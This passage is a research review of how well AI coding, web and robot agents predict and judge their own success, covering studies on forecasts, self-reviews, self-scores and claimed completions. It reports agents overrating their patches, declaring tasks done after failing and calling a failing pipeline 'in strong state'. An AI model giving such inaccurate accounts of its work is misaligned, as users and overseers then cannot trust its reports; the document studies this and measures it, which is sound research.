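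A simpler explanation is that the work isn't finished at the 75% mark. The fix may be only partly in place and the tests may still be failing, so the run looks worse than it will at the end. The reviewer's higher ratings fit this explanation, since Claude's average rose from 17% to 61% once there was a complete patch. But the reviewer also didn't see the struggle, which could explain the jump equally well.

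Later results favour the first explanation. In *Confidence Reasoning Graphs*, King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues (2026) had newer models read entire finished runs, including every error and failed test, and rate the chance of success. On the harder tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a related collection of repairs, GPT-5.6 Sol had an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of only 0.57. On a set of office tasks with many tools, where agents succeeded 39% of the time, its ECE was 0.58 and its AUROC 0.50. Another rater, a small Qwen model that had to break the task into parts before answering, gave most runs on every benchmark more than a 90% chance. Raters can evidently stay confident after reading every error in a run, provided that the run reaches an end. The raters in this study were different models from the agents, so the comparison with Kaddour and colleagues is loose.

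The formula c = p + b + w(E − p) shows why the averages can't be turned into an estimate of w. If Claude had no general optimism (b = 0), its forecast of 0.64 and success rate of 0.27 would imply these values:

| When Claude gave the rating | Average rating | Implied w |
|---|---|---|
| At 25% of the run | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| At 50% of the run | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| At 75% of the run | 0.17 | −0.27 |
| After the patch | 0.61 | 0.92 |

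The ratings more likely depend on whether the rater sees an unfinished run or a tidy patch than on Claude's forecast. For the forecast to explain them, Claude would have to be pulled strongly toward it, then overreact against it, then be pulled almost all the way back. None of the raters had a forecast, unless a new instance of the model silently forms the same expectation when it reads the task.

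### Why a forecast did about as well as a review

For all three models, forecasts made from only a task description had a higher AUROC than reviews made with a patch to examine. This is surprising, since the reviewer had more to go on.

| AUROC | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Review | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Review with instructions to find bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

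The differences could be due to chance. The 95% intervals for Claude's forecast (0.49 to 0.78) and its review (0.42 to 0.67) overlap. Kaddour and colleagues find it suggestive that the difference goes the same way for all three models, but if forecasts and reviews were equally good, that would happen one time in eight, and more often if the same tasks mislead all three. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't produce the large improvement one would hope for.

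Their explanation is that a plausible-looking patch reassures the reviewer. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to qutebrowser, a web browser. The forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and said the main risk was that the agent would have to know the exact name of an option in Chromium, the software underneath the browser, without being able to look it up. The reviewer saw a patch with a suitable-looking option and sensible handling of different versions, called the logic sound, and gave 82%, but the patch failed. The reviewer had the same task description, so it could have had the same worry, but a wrong option name can look as plausible in a patch as the correct one.

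This is close to the opposite of a pull toward expectation, since the reviewer would have been less wrong if it had stayed nearer to 45%. But the reviewer never saw the 45% and might have given 82% to any neat patch, so its error may not be an overreaction to the pleasant surprise of finding an answer to the hard part.

The result is also less surprising given how AUROC works. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues give the example of two tasks from Django, a web framework, which one agent attempted ten times each. It solved the first task nine times and the second once. A predictor that gives every attempt at the first task a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 runs, although it uses no information about individual attempts. Kaddour and colleagues' AUROC compares runs of different tasks, so a forecaster can score well just by distinguishing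 hard tasks from easy ones. A reviewer focused on the details of a patch may neglect the task's difficulty.

The forecasts were poor by this standard. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite an earlier statistical model that reached an AUROC of 0.79 on SWE-bench Verified from the problem statements alone, and 0.84 with more information about the tasks. Although that model was trained on data from other agents and tested on a different benchmark, its results suggest that task descriptions contain more information about difficulty than the models' forecasts used. Gemini gave an average forecast of 99%, rating almost every task as a near certainty, so it couldn't have used much of this information.

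Forecasts and reviews differed by an average of 15 points for GPT, 24 for Gemini and 20 for Claude. These figures come from a test in which Kaddour and colleagues combined the two estimates by taking either the lower or the higher one. The average difference between those combinations is the average distance between forecast and review. GPT's forecasts and reviews had nearly the same average, but individual reviews moved well above or below the forecasts.

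Taking the lower of the two ratings reduced the ECE relative to the review alone, from 0.42 to 0.32 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.31 for Claude, but made almost no difference for Gemini. The lower rating can never exceed the review's, so using it was bound to help raters that are nearly always too high. It didn't help them rank patches, with AUROCs between 0.53 and 0.57. Taking the higher rating gave GPT and Claude their best AUROCs, 0.68 and 0.65, along with the worst calibration among the estimates made after the patch was done. A low rating seems to have been weak evidence of failure when only one rater gave it and somewhat better evidence when both did.

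### Asking the reviewer to find bugs

A reviewer who sets out to confirm that a patch is correct may notice its good features and stop. Kaddour and colleagues therefore told a second group of reviewers to find problems, such as unusual inputs the patch would mishandle, before giving a rating. These reviews took about twice as many steps and cost $0.52 each instead of $0.23. The share of failed patches rated at 70% or more fell from 72% to 45%.

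In one case, the task was to make a search in OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, return a new identifier. The ordinary reviewer saw a sensible one-line addition and gave the patch an 85% chance of success. The bug-finding reviewer followed the data further and saw that a later function left the identifier out of the response. It gave the patch a 25% chance, and the patch failed.

The instructions could improve calibration on average in two ways. They could lead reviewers to find real faults, which would lower the ratings of bad patches more than those of good ones, or they could make reviewers more pessimistic about every patch. When only a quarter of patches work and the average rating is 70%, lowering every rating by the same amount also improves calibration. To distinguish the two effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared how far ratings fell for working and failing patches.

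| Average drop in rating | Working patches | Failing patches |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 11 points | 12 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 5 points | 18 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 points | 16 points |

GPT's reviewers gave lower ratings to good and bad patches alike. Rescaling their original ratings gave much better calibration than the new instructions did. In the formula, the instructions lowered b and left the response to evidence unchanged. Gemini's and Claude's reviewers seem to have gained some information from searching for bugs, since their ratings dropped more for bad patches and their AUROCs rose. But neither difference is statistically significant (p = 0.18 and 0.09), and the study couldn't have reliably detected a modest effect with only 22 working patches from Gemini and 27 from Claude.

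The bug-finding reviews also produced fewer unanimous wrong predictions, about 27 per 100 tasks compared with about 76 in the ordinary forecasts. In the forecasts, all three models' raters made the same prediction for 87% of tasks, and only 13% of those unanimous predictions were right. In the bug-finding reviews, they agreed on 44% of tasks and were right on 38% of those. Some of the drop may come from having a patch to read, because the comparison is with forecasts, not with ordinary reviews.

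King and colleagues reduce overconfidence with a more elaborate method. It breaks "the agent completed the task" into smaller claims, finds evidence for each in the run, rates each claim separately and multiplies the ratings. For example, five claims rated at 93% each give an overall rating of 70%. On SWE-bench Verified, the method halved the Qwen rater's ECE from 0.18 to 0.09, but its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.57. Multiplication lowers ratings whether or not the rater has found anything wrong. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the rater, the method improved AUROC on all three benchmarks by 0.05 to 0.17, so in that case it also added some information.

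Models' preference for their own work doesn't alone explain the overconfidence either. When Kaddour and colleagues had models review each other's patches on 25 tasks, the ratings were too high whichever model wrote or reviewed the patches. GPT rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own.

### Agents that rate their own runs

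In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked AI agents to predict their own success. They began with simpler work, the 1,140 short Python tasks in the BigCodeBench benchmark. They warned the models that a wrong prediction could lead to a very serious mistake, and asked for their chance of solving each task in a single attempt. Every model still overestimated its success rate, though most did better than chance at telling which tasks they would solve. More capable Claude models were less overconfident than weaker ones, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

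Newer models still make the same mistake on agent tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on command-line tasks before taking any action. GLM-5.2, the best calibrated, overestimated its success rate by 13 points on the easier of two benchmarks and 15 on the harder. Qwen3.5-9B, a much smaller model, overestimated its own by 38 and 41 points. Every model lowered its forecasts for the harder benchmark, but by less than its success rate fell. This hard-easy effect appeared before the agents had encountered any difficulty, so an agent is likely to be more unpleasantly surprised by a hard task than by an easy one.

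For the main test, Barkan and colleagues used 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and ten model configurations, five from OpenAI and five from Anthropic. Each agent could make up to 70 tool calls. After every call, it received a status message with the number of calls used and a request to estimate its chance of resolving the issue with the calls left. The researchers told each agent that the tasks ranged from easy to impossible and that it would be judged on the accuracy of its estimates, not on whether it succeeded. After submitting its work, the agent gave one last estimate.

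Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as it worked through a task, although the researchers had expected the estimates to improve as the agents became familiar with it. Only GPT-4o, the weakest model in the test, became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten configurations, all from OpenAI, ended with a significantly better AUROC than they had after the first tool call.

The Sonnet models' AUROC first rose and then fell below its starting point. Their confidence grew quickly in runs that would succeed and slowly in runs that would fail. For example, a model might start at 70% in both kinds of run and be at 90% in the successful runs and 75% in the failing ones halfway through, which separates them well. By the end, the failing runs might have nearly caught up, at 93% against 95%. Several Sonnet models then recovered some of the separation when the agent reviewed its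 submitted answer. *Last Step Matters* (2026) similarly reports that research agents' confidence predicts failure much better at the last step than halfway.

The reasoning models were no better than the others at predicting their success or updating their predictions, and some were worse. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports a similar result for agents predicting their own scores on long specialised tasks. More reasoning had almost no effect on their overestimates, while more detailed information about how to do the task reduced them sharply.

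A pull toward initial expectations can't by itself explain why the Sonnet models' confidence rose. Averaged over all tasks, the warranted estimate equals the success rate at every stage, and these models' first estimates were already above it. If they had only given those first estimates too much weight, their later estimates would have been between the first estimates and the success rate, but they rose instead. Overreaction to surprise can't explain the rise either if it is equally strong in both directions, because the surprises were bad on average and overreacting to them would have pushed the estimates too low.

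A lopsided response, in which the agent takes good signs at full value and discounts bad ones, could have this effect. *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of agents on AI research problems, found that agents chose a method early and took later steps as confirmation of it. When intermediate results were poor, they blamed the settings or the length of training rather than the method. In one run the agent wrote "Pipeline is in strong state" when its average score was about 17 and the baseline's was 3,395. If the Sonnet models treated failed tests this way, w would be near zero for good surprises and large for bad ones. But that would only slow the fall in ratings during failing runs. Something else, such as optimism that grows as the agent builds the patch, would have to raise them.

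### Nine contracts

In a separate experiment, Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, each paying $1 for a correct solution and charging $1 for a wrong one. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and was told explicitly whether the code had passed. The model could see this full history during later contracts, and it was instructed to treat earlier failures on accepted contracts as a sign of overconfidence.

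The researchers used 271 tasks that all the original models had solved and 193 that all of them had failed. They then built a series of contracts for every possible order of solvable and unsolvable tasks over nine places, which makes 2⁹ = 512. Whatever had happened before, the next task was solvable half the time, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. (They replaced some tasks for two models released later, to preserve the even odds.)

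After eight contracts, every model still put its average chance of success above 50%. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its estimates somewhat and its acceptance rate much more, to about half by the fifth contract. Its profits rose, although it didn't get better at distinguishing the tasks it could do from those it couldn't, as measured by AUROC. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned considerably more by the end. Most models' decisions followed from their estimates, with some added caution, so the high estimates cost them money.

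Some of the models' continued optimism after failures may be reasonable, rather than a pull toward their initial expectations. Suppose a model's initial estimate of 80% rests on the equivalent of ten earlier tasks, eight of which it solved. It then accepts eight contracts and fails four. Adding the new results to the old gives 12 successes in 18, or 67%. A model that had no way of knowing that the researchers had fixed the odds could therefore be right to stay above 50%. GPT-4.1's estimates are harder to justify this way because they barely changed.

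Agents also get less feedback than the design suggests, because an agent that declines a contract doesn't find out whether it would have succeeded. The feedback they do get is about other tasks, so an agent might fully accept that it failed the last three contracts and still be too optimistic about the fourth when it reads the description. In the formula, that would be general optimism, b, and it would produce the same persistently high average as a large w.

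### Why confidence fell in one study and rose in the other

In both studies, models estimated their chances of success while repairing software. Confidence fell in all three models that Kaddour and colleagues tested, but rose in all the Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested. The studies differ in almost every way that could affect the results.

| | Kaddour and colleagues | Barkan and colleagues |
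|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 100 from SWE-bench Pro | 499 from SWE-bench Verified |
| Rater | A separate agent on the same model | The agent doing the work |
| Material | The run so far | The agent's own context, with its earlier estimates |
| Timing | At 25%, 50% and 75% of the run | After every tool call |
| Instructions | Consider the approach, the root cause and signs of confusion | Estimate accurately, on tasks that may be easy or impossible |

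Some of the disagreement probably comes from when the estimates were made. The agents in the second study rarely needed all 70 tool calls. When one submitted its work early, Barkan and colleagues carried its last estimate forward to the remaining steps, so the end of their curves consists largely of estimates from agents that had submitted their work as finished. The first study's 75% checkpoint contains only unfinished runs. If we add its reviews of finished patches, confidence rises at the end there too, by 10 points for Gemini, 26 for GPT and 44 for Claude. Timing can't explain all of the disagreement, because the Sonnet models' confidence grew during the work even on tasks they went on to fail.

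The rater's position is another likely cause. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) suggests that an agent has an incentive to justify an action it has committed to. A separate rater has nothing to justify, and its instructions pointed it toward signs of confusion. Context length alone is a poor explanation. The paper quotes a survey's claim that a growing context inflates stated confidence, but Kaddour and colleagues' raters became less confident as the records they read grew longer.

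The choice of tasks and models may also contribute. SWE-bench Pro is the harder collection, so its runs probably contain more visible problems. No model appears in both studies. Claude Opus 4.5 might have grown more confident if it had rated its own runs, or Claude Sonnet 4.5 less confident as an outside reader, but no model rated the same runs from both positions, so we can't tell.

The second study comes closer to the conditions in which surprise could distort a rating, because each agent makes its own forecast, encounters the difficulty itself and can see its earlier estimates. But the researchers never altered those estimates, so a high final rating may be partly due to the earlier ones, or the same optimism may have produced them all.

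## Agents that forecast their time and then score their own programs

Researchers can also measure how hard an agent expects a job to be by asking how long it will take. *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware*, posted in August 2026, describes a study in which coding agents forecast their running time in minutes, did the work, and then scored it from 0 to 100. Each job also has a measured running time and an official score, so the study has nearly all the data needed to check whether surprise affects how agents score their own work.

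The jobs came from the 200-task benchmark introduced in *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026). An agent gets a compiled program and its documentation, and must write new code that behaves the same way. It can run the original program any number of times, but it can't read the program's code or use the internet. Hidden tests, typically several hundred per program, compare the copy with the original, and the score is the share of tests passed. The programs range from small command-line tools to the interpreter for the PHP language. Different models have difficulty with mostly the same programs.

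In the first experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked in Codex, their companies' tools for running models as agents. Each agent had to print its forecast as the first line of its output and its self-score just before it stopped. In the second experiment, which used the newer Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the researchers asked for the forecast separately from the work and for the self-score in a follow-up question. Therefore, only the agents in the first experiment could see their own forecast when they scored themselves.

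### What a time forecast measures

A time forecast is useful here only if it reflects how hard the job looks to the model, and there is some evidence that it does. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) gave models pairs of short tasks in which the one labelled harder took less time. In one pair, a hard coding exercise took 9.4 seconds and a medium logic puzzle took 10.1. GPT-5 picked the slower task in only 2 of 11 such pairs, worse than guessing, so it was probably judging difficulty rather than time. However, the sample is small, and the other three models scored close to chance.

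Whether a task turns out easier or harder than an agent expected can depend on the unit of measurement. GPT-5.5 forecast an average of 72 minutes per program and took 17.5, so measured by time, its jobs were much easier than expected. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), however, every model tested underestimated how many tokens (the chunks of text models process) a coding task would use. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that frontier agents were too optimistic about how much more budget they would need, and were willing to keep using it on tasks they were unlikely to complete. Agents also usually overestimate their chance of success. The same job can therefore take less time than an agent expected, use more tokens, and end in a failure it didn't foresee.

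This matters less if we compare forecasts with each other. An agent that doubles all its time forecasts might still give longer ones for programs it expects to be harder. Unfortunately, the forecasts in the first experiment hardly varied.

| | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Average forecast | 99 min | 72 min |
| Average running time | 85 min | 17.5 min |
| Range of running times | 10–177 min | 5–38 min |
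| Forecasts within a factor of 1.5 | 64% | 1% |
| Log-log slope | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Average share of tests passed | 65.1% | 60.5% |

The slope is β in the equation

log F = α + β log T + ε

where F is the forecast, T is the running time and ε is the part of the forecast that running time doesn't explain. If β were 1, a program that took ten times as long would get a forecast ten times as long. With β = 0.24, its forecast is only about 1.7 times as long, and with β = 0.19 about 1.5 times. Both models gave roughly an hour and a half for most programs. Opus 4.8 looks much better calibrated only because its runs happened to last about that long.

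A flat forecast makes surprise hard to separate from running time. If we measure surprise as the logarithm of actual time over forecast time, the equation gives

log(T/F) = (1 − β) log T − α − ε

For Opus 4.8, 76% of any difference in log running time passes straight into the measure of surprise. An agent with a completely flat forecast would seem more surprised by every longer run, even if it had formed no view at all about that particular program. (Chance variation in running times also lowers β somewhat, so the agents may have distinguished between programs slightly better than the slopes suggest.)

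In the second experiment, the researchers sometimes gave the agents the program's documentation before asking for a forecast, or let them try the program out. Neither consistently improved accuracy, and both made Sol's forecasts longer. Sol may have discovered that the programs were more complicated than they sounded and reasonably expected them to be harder. But the longer forecasts were less accurate, because Sol usually stopped after about thirty minutes, whatever the program.

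Sol's habit of stopping shows that running time is also a weak measure of how much difficulty an agent encountered. Opus 4.8 worked about five times as long as GPT-5.5 but passed only about 5 percentage points more of the tests. The tool matters too, since GPT models take about 2.5 times as many turns in Claude Code as in Codex. Agents also decide when they are done, so a short run may mean the program was easy or the agent gave up. But giving up isn't the main reason runs finish ahead of forecast. On a wider set of tasks, counting only runs that scored at least 95%, Sol still forecast 9.9 times the actual running time, and Claude Fable 5 forecast 3.1 times.

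The follow-up paper, *AgentTime*, reports less flat forecasts, with slopes of 0.89 for Claude Fable 5.1 and Sol, and 1.12 for GPT-6 Astra. It measured these slopes across 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, ranging from quick exam questions to research projects that take hours. A model could get a slope near 1 on this mix by recognising the kind of task, even if it couldn't tell an easy program from a hard one.

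An agent must also notice an overrun to be surprised by it. Agents usually can, because their records contain many timestamps and messages about how long commands took. When asked how long a finished run had lasted, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Without the time cues, the factor rose to 5.38.

### Self-scores mostly in the eighties

Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both overrated their programs by an average of 20 points, and their self-scores had little relation to the official ones. They often gave themselves about 80 even when the program had done much worse. Sol overrated its programs by 7 points on average, and it gave scores in the mid-90s to several that passed fewer than half the tests. Opus 5 underrated its programs by 11 to 15 points on average. It gave 86 to two programs that had scored 99.5% and 96.7%.

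Adding each model's average error to its average official score changes the impression that Opus 5 is the one modest model among overconfident ones.

| | Official score | Average error | Implied average self-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65 | +20 | 85 |
| GPT-5.5 | 61 | +20 | 81 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82 | +7 | 89 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 97 | −11 to −15 | 82 to 86 |

All four models gave themselves between 80 and 90 on average, while their official scores ranged from 61 to 97. This assumes that the average scores and errors cover the same runs. Opus 5 may have underrated itself mainly because its programs were better, not because it judged more strictly than Opus 4.8. It also could have overrated itself by only about 3 points.

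The first experiment also provides a rough check on whether surprise affects self-scores. GPT-5.5 typically forecast about four times as long as it needed and Opus 4.8 only 1.16 times, but both overrated their work by about 20 points. If the gap between forecast and experience drove self-scores, the two models should have misjudged their work by different amounts. The comparison covers only two models, which differ in much besides their forecasts, so it can't rule out an effect of surprise in individual runs. But general optimism, or a habit of answering "about 80", explains the averages more simply.

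The most extreme misjudgment came on php-src, the PHP interpreter. Opus 5 and Sol both judged that the work had gone badly, but they still gave themselves about 70%, perhaps 10 to 20 points below their usual self-scores. Their official scores were 7% and 14.5%, roughly 70 to 90 points below their usual level.

A pull toward expectation would produce such a small adjustment if the agents had expected to do well. But they may not have, since PHP is famous, its interpreter is huge, and agents give long forecasts for similar projects. For LuaJIT, an implementation of another programming language, Fable 5 forecast 480 minutes and Sol forecast 240. If the agents expected php-src to be very hard, their failure didn't surprise them much, and something else kept their self-scores high.

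The official score may be part of the explanation. Yang, Lieret and colleagues warn that the share of tests passed doesn't reliably match the share of the program that works. An agent might rebuild most of a programming language correctly but get wrong one basic feature that nearly every test uses. It could then reasonably guess 70% and score 7%. A grading error can have the same effect. In the later *AgentTime* experiments, the researchers' software put an impossibly old date on submitted files, which made 14 of 47 programs fail to build and score 0 until the researchers regraded them. An agent that had rated one of those programs at 85 would have looked very overconfident, though it couldn't have known about the dates.

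### When and how the researchers asked

A reader commenting on *Your Agents Are Not Time Aware* pointed out two problems with the self-scores. One is that asking "How well did you do?" after the agent has handed in its work may imply that the work wasn't very good, which could have led Opus 5 to underrate itself. A researcher on the study agreed that asking during the run might produce higher scores and promised to test this.

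The existing data can't show whether the timing of the question affects self-scores, because the two older models scored themselves during the run and the two newer ones did so afterwards. Any difference between the pairs could come from the timing, the models or the quality of the programs. *AgentTime* repeats the self-scores and acknowledges that these early experiments don't isolate the effect of timing. Still, Sol overrated itself when asked afterwards, so asking later doesn't always produce modest self-scores.

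The reader also objected to the wording of the first experiment's prompt, which told agents to estimate the score "from your own sense of effort". An agent could take this as a question about how well it did or about how hard it tried. The ambiguity is especially harmful in a study of surprise because the prompt itself could create either of two patterns. When a job turns out harder than expected, an agent that reports how hard it tried will give a higher score, which looks just like pull toward expectation. An agent that takes its effort as a sign of trouble will give a lower score, which looks like overreaction if it falls too far.

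### A regression for the effect of surprise

With a forecast, a running time, a self-score S and an official score Q for every run, the obvious analysis is a regression:

S − Q = a + λ log(T/F) + γQ + error

If the logarithm is to base 2, λ is how many points the self-score rises, at a given official score, each time the ratio of actual to forecast time doubles. λ should be positive if the self-score is pulled toward what the agent expected, and negative if the agent overreacts to the surprise.

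The equation has to include the official score. Suppose an agent forecasts 90 minutes for every program and always gives itself 85. It rebuilds a small tool in 30 minutes and passes 95% of the tests, so it finishes early and underrates itself by 10 points. It then spends 180 minutes on an interpreter and passes 45%, so it finishes late and overrates itself by 40. Overruns and overrating go together, even though the agent gives both programs the same score. Among runs with the same official score, the pattern disappears and λ is zero.

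The flat forecasts create another problem. When F hardly varies, λ mostly measures whether agents rate longer runs differently. It is better to enter the two times separately:

S = a + λ₁ log T + λ₂ log F + δQ + error

The coefficient λ₂ measures whether, among runs that took equally long and scored equally well, agents that expected a quicker job rated themselves higher. A negative λ₂ would suggest that expectations pull self-ratings toward them, and a positive one would suggest overreaction. Psychologists have had the same problem with measures of mismatch. *Beyond Difference Scores* compares analyses that use the gap between two measures of self-esteem with polynomial regression, which keeps the measures separate, and argues that the choice of method can change the conclusions. Polynomial regression would also allow good and bad surprises to have effects of different sizes. But the forecasts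 of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 vary so little that any estimate of λ₂ from them would be imprecise.

Even a clear result from the simpler regression could mislead. The official score is a noisy measure of what the agent had reason to believe, since a hidden fault can ruin a program that looked sound. Long runs tend to be on harder programs, so running time provides some of the information that the score misses. An agent whose self-scores exactly matched its evidence would then show a negative λ, as if it had overreacted. Confidence may also affect running time, because an agent stops working when it thinks its program is finished, and that would also make λ negative.

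Repeating the first experiment several times on each program would avoid much of this. Every run of a program starts from the same prompt, so if one agent forecasts 60 minutes on its first line and another forecasts 120, the difference arises by chance, almost as if an experimenter had assigned the forecasts. Researchers could then compare the two groups' self-scores, after checking that the groups didn't differ in running times or official scores. Repeated forecasts from the second experiment wouldn't help, because the agents that scored themselves never saw those forecasts.

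Neither the August post nor *AgentTime*, published in October 2026, reports such a regression. *AgentTime* has the more varied forecasts, but its main experiments didn't ask agents to score their work. Adding that question would supply the missing data, on tasks where surprise is less closely tied to running time. With a slope of 0.89, only 11% of a difference in log running time carries over into the measure of surprise, and most of the remaining variation in surprise comes from errors in the agent's forecast.

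## Web tasks and exam problems made harder without warning

Experimenters can surprise an agent by giving it the same instructions twice and making the task harder the second time. Since the instructions don't change, the agent should start with the same expectation both times. Any difference in its final judgment must then come from what happened during the work.

In the formula c = p + b + w(E − p), making a task harder without warning lowers p and leaves b and E unchanged. If the agent's rating is pulled strongly toward its expectation (a large w), the rating should barely change even when the task becomes much harder.

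### Clicks that stop working

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison with agents that operate websites. They built ten working sites, including a shop, a calendar and an email service, and wrote 149 tasks for them. Eight models attempted every task on the normal site and on six altered versions, with a limit of 100 steps per attempt. Scripts checked the page after each action for milestones such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly, so an agent's claims did not affect its score.

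| Version of the site | What changed | Milestones passed |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Nothing | 54% |
| Cluttered code | Hidden elements, decoys and broken-up text | 50% |
| Distorted layout | Rotated, resized and shifted elements | 46% |
| Unreliable actions | Clicks and text entries failed 35% of the time | 46% |
| Pop-ups | Windows interrupted the task | 43% |
| Double-click, rule shown | Some single clicks no longer worked, and the page explained this | 31% |
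| Double-click, rule hidden | The same change with no explanation | 26% |

Changing how clicks worked hurt the agents' performance the most by far. Under the hidden rule, a single click only selected an item, and opening it took a double-click. People completed every task, averaging 7.7 steps compared with 7.0 on the normal site. The agents mostly kept trying what had already failed. They took the same action at least twice in a row in 96% of their runs, up from 58% on the normal site, and one run contained the same action 92 times in a row.

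Showing the rule on the page helped some models much more than others. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 39% of milestones with the rule shown and 29% with it hidden, while Zhipu's GLM-4.6V passed about 21% either way. Agents shown the rule do get a warning, but only after they have reached the site.

### Claims that outnumber successes

Each run ended when the agent declared the task done, declared it impossible, or ran out of steps. Bai and colleagues counted declaring the task done as a claim of success. Even on the normal sites, agents claimed more successes than they achieved. Under the double-click rules, their real successes fell sharply but their claims stayed comparatively high. In the most extreme case, they claimed 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

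The ratio of claimed to actual successes can be this high even if the agent claims fewer successes on the altered site. Suppose an agent claims 80 successes on the normal site and achieves 60, for a ratio of 1.3. If it claims 53 on the altered site and achieves 10, the ratio is 5.3, although its claims have fallen by about a third.

Run lengths suggest that agents claimed success less often under the hidden double-click rule. Runs averaged 62 steps on the normal sites and 91 under the rule, close to the limit of 100, at which a run ends without a claim. If runs that stopped early averaged 50 steps in both versions, then 76% stopped early on the normal sites and only 19% under the hidden rule. Many of the agents that struggled most visibly therefore probably never claimed success, and the false claims may come largely from runs that seemed to be going well.

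A yes-or-no claim of success can also hide a large change in confidence. An agent that declares a task done whenever it thinks success is more likely than not would make the same claim even after correctly lowering its estimate from 95% to 55%.

A declaration of success may not express a judgment. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents in simulated physical environments, notes that a model may report success because it misjudges the situation or because it ends runs that way by default. The agents' behaviour alone couldn't show which explanation was right.

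### Trouble the agent doesn't notice

An agent can be surprised only by difficulty that it notices. Suppose an agent is 80% sure that it can change a delivery address in an online shop, but the new address never reaches the shop's server. The agent's final rating of its own success could be too high for different reasons.

| What happens | Warranted chance | Agent's rating |
|---|---|---|
| The page falsely confirms the change, and the agent doesn't check | 0.80 | 0.80 |
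| The page still shows the old address, but the agent overlooks it | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| The agent remarks that the old address is still there | 0.30 | 0.60 |

With the false confirmation, the trajectory contains no sign of trouble, so the rating is reasonable even though the task failed. The agent should have checked, but it didn't misjudge the evidence it had. If the agent overlooks the old address, the formula gives w = 1. That would suggest a complete pull toward the forecast, but the forecast may have had no influence. Only an agent that remarks on the old address has noticed something surprising that it could then misjudge. Its rating could reflect either a partial pull toward the forecast (w = 0.6) or 30 points of general optimism.

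False confirmations cause many failures on websites. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, ran 519 tasks on normal and altered copies of seven sites, using newer models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They scored each run by the data on the server at the end. For six agents that read pages as text, the alterations reduced pass rates by an average of 22.9 percentage points. On a sample of 140 tasks, people's first-attempt pass rate fell by 10 points.

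Of the common alterations, the most damaging was a response that reported success while leaving the server unchanged. Agents failed 70% of the runs that included such a response. In one run, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for a purchase, received a false confirmation and finished at its fifth step without checking the order. It had completed the same task on the normal site.

Alterations that relied only on such silent failures cut pass rates by 51.5 points, while those that only added decoys, such as near-identical products, cut them by 4.8. The two groups involved different tasks, so Yin and colleagues don't treat this as a controlled comparison. But the large gap suggests that the agents coped much better with complications they could see on the page. The agents could have detected every alteration, and the prompt included an instruction to verify the task before finishing, so they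 often failed mainly because they didn't check.

Between 54% and 85% of the altered runs that an agent ended as finished had failed, depending on the agent. Not all of these were false claims of success, because an agent could also end a run this way just to give an answer. Four of the six agents ended 99–100% of their altered runs as finished, so a user could learn almost nothing from that about which runs had worked. Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 ended only about 65% of theirs this way, but more than half of those had failed too.

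Yin and colleagues classify 75% of the text-reading agents' failures as "belief failures", in which the agent finished with a required change missing. The evidence does not establish that the agents believed they had succeeded. For the largest subgroup, a program looked for words such as "submitted" or "done" in the agent's last recorded thought, so "the form was not submitted" would have counted.

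Agents also claim success when they have evidence of failure. In *RUIBench* (2026), coding agents controlled robots and received images of the results. Claude Code claimed completion in 82.1% of its failed episodes and Codex in 70.9%. A fresh judge that saw only the final images the agents had already received recognised 70.2% of Claude Code's false claims and 80.9% of Codex's.

In those episodes, the agent claimed success even though its trajectory warranted a low rating. It may have missed the failure in the images, or it may have seen a sign of trouble and trusted its plan anyway. The judge's better performance fits both explanations, because the judge had only one question to answer and no plan of its own. Catching false claims would also be weaker evidence of good judgment if the judge rejected many genuine successes.

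*RUIBench* includes a small test of whether making trouble more noticeable helps. When the software told agents which of their actions had failed, the share of failed episodes that ended in a completion claim fell only from 87.5% to 81.2%. These percentages would fit a sample of 16 failed episodes, in which case the difference would be one episode. Reporting failed actions also has limited value, because a robot can carry out every movement correctly and still put an object in the wrong place.

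A forecast might also influence what an agent notices. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) found that false claims of success were more common on easier tasks, where agents claimed completion after little exploration. If an agent checks less because it expects an easy task, its forecast keeps evidence of failure out of the trajectory, and its final rating stays high. The formula wouldn't count this as distortion, since p stays high as well, but the rating would mislead a user just as much.

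### Exam problems with an irrelevant passage

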